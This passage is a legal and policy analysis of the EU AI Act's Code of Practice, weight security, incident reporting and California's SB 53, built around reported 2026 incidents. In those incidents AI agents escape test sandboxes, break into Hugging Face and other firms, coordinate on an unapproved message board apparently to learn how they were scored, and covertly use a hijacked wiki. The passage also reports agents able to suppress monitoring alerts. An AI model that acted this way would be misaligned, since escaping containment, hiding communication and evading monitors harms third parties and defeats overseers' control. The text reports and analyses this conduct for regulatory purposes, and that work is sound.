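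Alder tests a version of the model without safeguards. The model takes over the undefended network in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%, which is just below Tier 2. But signatories must add a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in their tests and for later improvements in the model. Alder uses a margin of 10 percentage points, so it treats any result of 40% or more as Tier 2.

Even that margin is thin. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 66%. If Alder had seen 45 successes in 100 runs, the interval would have been about 36% to 55%. The Code does not specify a number of runs, but it lists a large enough sample as one way to show that a test is sound.

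Testers need enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the Code's assessment process or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

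#### Is the risk acceptable?

Alder now has to show that its Tier 2 safeguards are strong enough. Its analysts expect 1,000 serious attempts at misuse in the first year if anyone can buy access. They estimate that refusals will stop 90% of these attempts and that account monitoring will catch 80% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 successful attempts

This calculation assumes that getting past the refusals does not make the monitoring easier to avoid. If the same trick defeats both, as many as 100 attempts could succeed. Selling only to vetted security teams would cut the expected number of attempts to 200. Four of those would succeed, or as many as 20 if the same trick defeated both safeguards.

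Alder's framework allows no more than 25 successful attempts a year. Open sale could exceed that limit, but selling only to vetted users stays within it even in the worse case. Alder therefore starts with 40 vetted organisations and plans to admit more if monitoring finds little misuse.

Alder chose the limit of 25 itself. With a limit of 10, it would have had to improve the safeguards or hold the model back, while a limit of 150 could have justified selling to anyone.

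A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. This rule covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so it can apply before the company releases the model.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists staged access, vetted users, refusals, and monitoring of inputs and outputs as examples of safeguards, but requires none of them. The safeguards a developer chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. After release, the developer must keep looking for misuse, for example by checking known malware and software repositories, and must give independent researchers free access for testing.

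The Code also addresses who inside the company should make these judgements. For example, a company may assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a checklist for dividing up the work.

#### The model report

Alder puts its reasoning and evidence into a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. Alder's conclusion would be wrong, for example, if someone found a trick that defeats both refusals and monitoring more often than expected. The report must also include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the limits of the safeguards and the company's plans for developing the model over the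 next six months.

Alder should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that Alder is acting in good faith, Alder may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its main justification. Alder does not have to wait for approval.

A developer normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, though a significant change can require an earlier update. For example, Alder would have to repeat the assessment and update the report before offering customers a new tool that made the model much better at breaking into networks.

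### Where companies draw the line

Alder's Tier 3 rules out release, but a signatory's highest tier does not have to, as OpenAI's current practice shows. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California law. The company still bases its decisions, including its High and Critical ratings, on its older Preparedness Framework.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it required stronger safeguards before release. A Critical rating therefore means that ordinary safeguards are not enough. The risk becomes unacceptable only if OpenAI decides that the stronger safeguards are not enough either.

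Google is another signatory. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, though Google may have changed that wording since. Google's threshold also depends on who would use the help and what they could already do without it, whereas OpenAI's Critical test is mostly about what the model can do by itself.

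Google's and OpenAI's tests could give different results for the same model. A model that helped thousands of amateurs run successful extortion schemes but could not break into a hardened network alone might meet Google's test. It would not meet OpenAI's test for Critical capability, although it might well be rated High. Google's test is closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent, but it is harder to check in a laboratory. Its wording is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's.

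Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident involving more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. If that account is complete, OpenAI's definition is narrower than the AI Act's, which also covers significant impact on the EU market. A spying campaign that copied trade secrets from hundreds of European companies could have such an impact without meeting either of OpenAI's thresholds.

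#### Does the Code improve on what companies already did?

CSET argues that the chapter goes far beyond earlier industry practice, citing reviews from before the Code took effect. These found that hardly any companies had defined how much risk they would accept. One found that fewer than half of the companies it reviewed reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Soder and Prović add that earlier voluntary commitments left companies to decide what to test, when to test it and how to record the results. The Code covers all three, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the underlying law.

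The strongest criticism is that developers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET acknowledges this but argues that setting the limits in advance stops a company from relaxing them when it wants to release a particular model. CSET also criticises how little signatories have to publish. They must publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

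CSET's point about fixing the limits in advance is only partly convincing, because signatories can change their frameworks, as OpenAI did under pressure in August. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

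Those steps seem to have made OpenAI more cautious, and the Code requires a developer to review its framework when a serious incident casts doubt on it. But a company could use the same process to loosen its limits just before a profitable release. It would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new framework within five business days, which makes a quiet change difficult. However, the Code sets no fixed limit that the AI Office could use to reject the new framework.

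### Protecting the weights from spies

The fourth duty in Article 55(1), to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, is especially important for a cyber-capable model. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the developer's account checks or monitoring, and can try to train away its refusals. Vetting customers is of little use once the weights are stolen.

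The Code requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers the developer intends to withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues describe the latter as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. These attackers already have extensive hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

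State actors are not on that list. The description closely matches the third of five attacker levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that the Code mentions as relevant guidance. The third level covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth and fifth cover operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations, mainly those of states.

Signatories must still guard against some theft by states. They must defend against spies who have infiltrated the company, whoever sent them. Their Security Goal must also include "other expected threat actors" and take account of their models' current and likely future capabilities. A developer whose model can take over well-protected networks would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service is likely to want it.

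Alder could therefore write a security goal that covers only criminals and insiders, but it would have to defend that choice in its model report. The AI Office could reply that the goal left out an obvious threat, and for a model like Astra, the AI Office would have the better argument. The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

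Keeping states out would take more than naming them in the goal. The Code's standard measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, limiting access, checking staff backgrounds and hiring people to attempt break-ins. These would make theft harder for anyone, but the Code contains no claim that they would stop a determined intelligence service. RAND concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

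A rule requiring developers to fully protect their models against theft by any state might keep the most capable models off the EU market, at least for now. European defenders would then lose access to them, as they would under a ban. The Code avoids that outcome by letting each developer choose its own security goal, which the AI Office can challenge. However, a state could still steal a model from a company that meets the Code's minimum.

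The minimum may also be getting harder to meet. Ten professionals with €1 million could do far more with the models of late 2026 than with those available when the Code was published in July 2025. AISI's tests used networks without active defenders, so they do not measure how much easier it has become to steal from an AI company. Still, a developer that last reviewed its defences in 2025 has good reason to test them again.

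## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and the first EU enforcement

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents behind the attack were its own. It had been testing how well its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more powerful, unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's live systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says they seem to have done so without any human telling them to.

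OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was probably to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Early accounts had said that they wanted the answers.

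The break-in did little damage compared with what such models could do. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The state filed a separate suit on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

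Anthropic reported similar incidents on 30 July, when it said that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

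Google said in September that a Gemini model had also accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

### Was the break-in a "serious incident"?

Under Article 55, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

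- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained that this confuses them when they try to set up a reporting process.

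Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the Hugging Face break-in arguably led to none of these four outcomes. The best argument for reporting it rests on the third, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and an intrusion that exposed European users' personal data could qualify. The fourth might cover the cost of repairing the damaged systems, but the Act doesn't say how much harm to property is "serious".

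The Code of Practice is broader. It sets deadlines for a signatory's first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists four of them:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
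| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The second row has no counterpart in the Act's definition. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. OpenAI signed the Code, so ignoring the five-day deadline would have been awkward. A court would still start from Article 3(49), and might find that a developer need not report a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

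Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who think that this break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be, put their doubt in the title of their article: the Act requires incident reporting "if we're lucky". Luck does play a part under the Act's definition, because the duty to report depends on what the agents happen to damage once they are out. Suppose that agents escape from the same badly secured test on five occasions:

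| Invented incident | Does it meet the Act's definition? | Code deadline |
|---|---|---|
| They permanently disable part of a power grid | Yes | 2 days |
| They copy European customers' personal data from a company | Probably | 5 days |
| They enter a company's network but copy no personal data and do little damage | Doubtful | 5 days |
| They use an abandoned website to exchange messages | Probably not | None that clearly applies |
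| The developer stops them just before they reach the internet | No | None |

The developer's security has the same weakness in all five cases. A regulator that heard only about the first two would learn of the weakness after the harm, when it could have learned of it from the last case without any harm.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, therefore recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the worst cases. EU rules do not require such investigations, and METR's took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

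If companies had to report every strange test result, they would have a reason to test less, and the AI Office would have to read many reports about minor events. Arnold and Llerena accept that badly designed rules can discourage testing. They suggest requiring every company to do a minimum amount of testing and letting companies report most incidents periodically, with urgent reports only for the most severe. Periodic reporting seems workable for near misses, but it wouldn't suit an ongoing intrusion, where the victim needs to know at once.

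### What OpenAI reported, and when

At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to a report carried by Euronext. So the Commission knew about OpenAI's part in the break-in by 21 July at the latest. Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it realised that the agents were its own, which the public dates do not show.

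It is also unclear whether this first notice was a formal incident report. The officials spoke of bilateral contacts and said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily. If that is right, OpenAI informed the Commission without conceding that it was required to. It would have given up little by filing formally, since the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

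A second OpenAI case did produce a formal report. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly, so the report's date could decide whether there was "undue delay".

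The wiki incident closely resembles the fourth row of the table of invented incidents. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI may therefore have gone beyond what the Act required by reporting it, which is to its credit. But its handling of the Medicare breach counts against it. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general enquiries inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

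### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, and the reporting duty matters only if it does. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 55 also applies only if a model has been "placed on the market". OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was the research model it had never released.

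Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report also quotes him as saying that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews the opposite. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

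The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but the Commission still has to find that rule in the Act. The official's test is where the damage occurs, while the Act's test for model developers is whether the company has placed the model on the EU market. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention impact on the EU market, but only to describe the risks a developer must manage once the Act applies. If the Commission relied only on the effects of the escape, Scannell would probably have the stronger argument.

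Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, in which a provider gathers data on whether a system works as intended and complies with the rules. The phrase does not cover this incident, because the agents reached strangers' networks during a laboratory test and neither company meant to test its models there.

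The Commission's better arguments concern models that the companies already sell. If OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, that model was past the phase "prior to" market placement that Article 2(8) describes. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with the filters off, alongside a model that nobody could buy. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so removing the filters would not obviously create a new model.

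Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale and use. That wording is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything inside the laboratory is exempt. One way to reconcile the two provisions is that a company has no duties for a model it never sells, but once it sells a model, it is also responsible for the risks of developing it further. On that reading, the Act would cover Sol's part in the break-in but probably not the research model's.

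*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) goes further and argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The Commission already treats internal use as covered if the model is essential to a product or service for other people. A research model that only took tests would not meet that condition, but one that also wrote the code for a commercial product, or produced the training data for its successor, might come closer.

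The Commission may make an argument of this kind. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge how the company managed risk and use the escape as evidence. This is easier to defend than a claim that the escape itself put a model on the market. It also fits the Code, under which both companies promised to keep their safety frameworks up to date and to review them after serious incidents.

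Timing is another difficulty, because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. A company fined for what it did in July would probably argue that the penalty was retroactive. The Commission could avoid much of that dispute by focusing on what the companies did from August onwards, such as how quickly they repaired their test environments and whether they reassessed the models they were selling.

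None of this would compensate Hugging Face. The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, and the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to try again.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers form a rough sequence. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out article by article.

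Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. A company that sends an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine even if it has broken no other rule. That risk is the main difference between a formal request and the informal exchanges of the previous year.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand the access needed. It can use this power when the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also lead to an evaluation.

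Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The two usually talk first, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The company can then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. The court will probably settle the meaning of the research exemption eventually.

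On 11 September, Regnier told a journalist who asked about the OpenAI incidents that the Act was "fully enforced" and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "even recall AI models". It was unusual for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. A recall removes a model from the market, but OpenAI's research model had never been on the market. A recall order against OpenAI could therefore affect only the products that European customers use, including those that companies rely on to find and fix flaws in their own software. An order to improve the security of test environments would address the actual problem with much less disruption, if the Commission can show that the Act covers those environments.

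### What the Commission has done so far

In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. According to Cornelißen, most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

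The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Euronews added that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, described the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October without naming the companies. She said they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

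The Commission asked more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission still lacked a full list more than three months after the break-in.

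The EU is investigating the two companies in the ordinary sense of the word, as several outlets have said, but it had not opened a formal case by 6 December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

| Article | Power | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
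|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand information | Requests by October, further questions in November |
| 92 | Evaluate models and demand access | None announced |
| 93 | Order changes, restrictions or a recall | None announced |
| 101 | Fine | None |

Separately, ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Anthropic had offered access to its models, which the Commission had sought without success in the spring, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA can therefore learn what the models can do, which helps it warn governments and network operators. But access that depends on a company's offer is weaker than access under Article 92, because a company that refuses the latter risks a fine.

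An open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asks the Commission to be ready to use every step after the information requests, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its supporters include two Members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The Commission's slower pace is understandable, because if it lost its first case on the research exemption, other developers could cite the judgment whenever something went wrong in a test.

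### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff. In a written answer to a Member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of those had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different dates.

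Either number looks small for the work involved. Thirty-six people is about one for each company that received a request in August, and a single incident at OpenAI required someone to reconstruct the behaviour of 1,200 agents. That ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because many of the companies that received requests probably have no systemic-risk model. If the Code's drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 developers of such models, the unit has between two and seven people for each. The Commission can also hire outside experts for evaluations.

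Even so, seven people would struggle to check the security of a company like OpenAI from Brussels. The open letter objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the amount of computing power used in training and the results of safety tests. Jahangir also questions whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

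More staff would help the AI Office handle the incidents it hears about, but at their October meeting with Virkkunen, members of the Scientific Panel worried that many incidents go unreported. The record so far supports their concern. The Next Web points out that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the German-language wiki, and that outside researchers found them instead. Researchers also revealed in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May.

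## OpenAI's "High" cyber rating, California's SB 53 and the state's lawsuit

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. California's main law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), expressly covers models that a company develops and uses only internally. But when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026, the title page of its complaint cited two older, more general laws rather than SB 53.

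SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets few safety standards of its own. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which makes a company's own promises legally binding. But the framework only has to address "catastrophic risk", and the act's definition of that term excludes many attacks people carry out with a model's help.

### Who has to comply

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would be over the EU's threshold but well under California's. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion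 tokens to reach California's threshold.

Later training by the developer counts towards the total. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much computing power, or intends to. A firm that downloaded someone else's frontier model and used little computing power to retrain it for hacking would not be a frontier developer. A company is covered as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

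The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money and still be below that threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
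| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty for a breach | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

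A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

The act sets no minimum standard for any of these arrangements. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and normally bring in outside evaluators. A California framework must describe the developer's approach to thresholds and outside assessment, but a short, undemanding description might be enough.

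### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Three conditions have to come together. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it or using it internally, will materially contribute to harm. The harm has to come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that causes property damage or losses above $1 billion. And the model must do one of the following in that incident:

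- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human involvement
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if any one were enough. The act also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

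#### A cyberattack with nobody in charge

The second item covers a cyberattack only if the model engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The act doesn't define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. On a literal reading, the clause excludes an ordinary criminal attack, because the criminal supervises every step, even if the developer knows nothing about it.

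Suppose that each of these invented attacks causes $2 billion in property damage:

| What happens | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A gang gives a model a target and a goal, then leaves it alone for a week | Probably |
| A gang has the model write attack code and runs the attack itself | No |
| A model does nearly all the work, but a person approves three important steps | Unclear |
| Agents escape from a test and attack a payment network | Yes, because they evade their developer's control |

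The third row will matter most as models improve. If three approvals count as meaningful oversight, a highly automated attack falls outside the definition if the attacker is occasionally involved. Otherwise, a court has to decide how many approvals would be enough. The Attorney General could point to SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. One of the act's findings also mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and refers to malicious uses as well as malfunctions, but a finding cannot remove a condition from the definition.

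The case for the condition is that a general coding model helps millions of people, and its developer cannot supervise what each of them does with the code. The person who directs an attack is also already committing a crime. The same reasoning would apply to weapons, but the legislature chose to count expert-level help with a biological weapon even if a human terrorist directs every step.

The EU's Code has almost the opposite emphasis, since its cyber-offence risk mainly concerns people who misuse a model. A developer that assessed only the cyberattacks in SB 53's definition would therefore miss most of the cyber-offence risk that the Code covers.

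It can also be hard to tell whether an attack does enough harm to meet the definition. If a gang used a model to extort $3 million from each of 400 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the definition covers the campaign only if all 400 attacks are a "single incident". Property can be intangible, so trade secrets could count, but a court would have to decide whether copying a secret causes a "loss" when the owner still has the original. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count.

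Smaller attacks can still matter to a framework, because the definition covers risks and not only harm that has already happened. A break-in that costs $1 million can be evidence that the same model could cause a much worse one. But a developer can reasonably omit risks that could never reach the threshold from the framework SB 53 requires.

### What a developer has to report

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

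- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the first three, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might fit the fourth, which does not require harm but excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. That exclusion probably would not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and an unapproved message board is not obviously deceptive.

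A later discovery looks like a better candidate. California says OpenAI reported in early October that it had found internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that had actually done this by deception during ordinary work would come close to the wording of the fourth category.

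The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report about either event, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles, such as sales, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

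### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber rating is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but was treating it as High as a precaution.

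The precautionary High rating meant that OpenAI had to add safeguards before releasing the model, as its framework requires for any High model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitored its use automatically and kept some advanced capabilities for trusted users.

The watchdog, the Midas Project, said the framework required more than these safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework also called for protection against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without this protection.

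OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report that came with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

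Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI treated uncertain evidence inconsistently. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy either, and it relied on substitute measures, but there it resolved the doubt in favour of fewer safeguards. This inconsistency does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework, but it makes the company's claim to have taken a precautionary approach less convincing.

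#### How a company label became a legal duty

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework faced mainly criticism, unless its statements misled customers or investors. SB 53 makes the breach itself unlawful. In the Midas Project's account, OpenAI chose to rate the model High, the rating triggered safeguards under its framework, and SB 53 required OpenAI to follow that framework, so no official had to decide how dangerous the model was.

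The disputed safeguards are also close to the centre of SB 53. They are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and a model evading control is one of the act's three routes to catastrophic risk. Many of the safeguards OpenAI applied, such as refusing to help people steal credentials, are aimed at human attackers. OpenAI's measures were therefore strongest against this kind of misuse, which the act's definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out.

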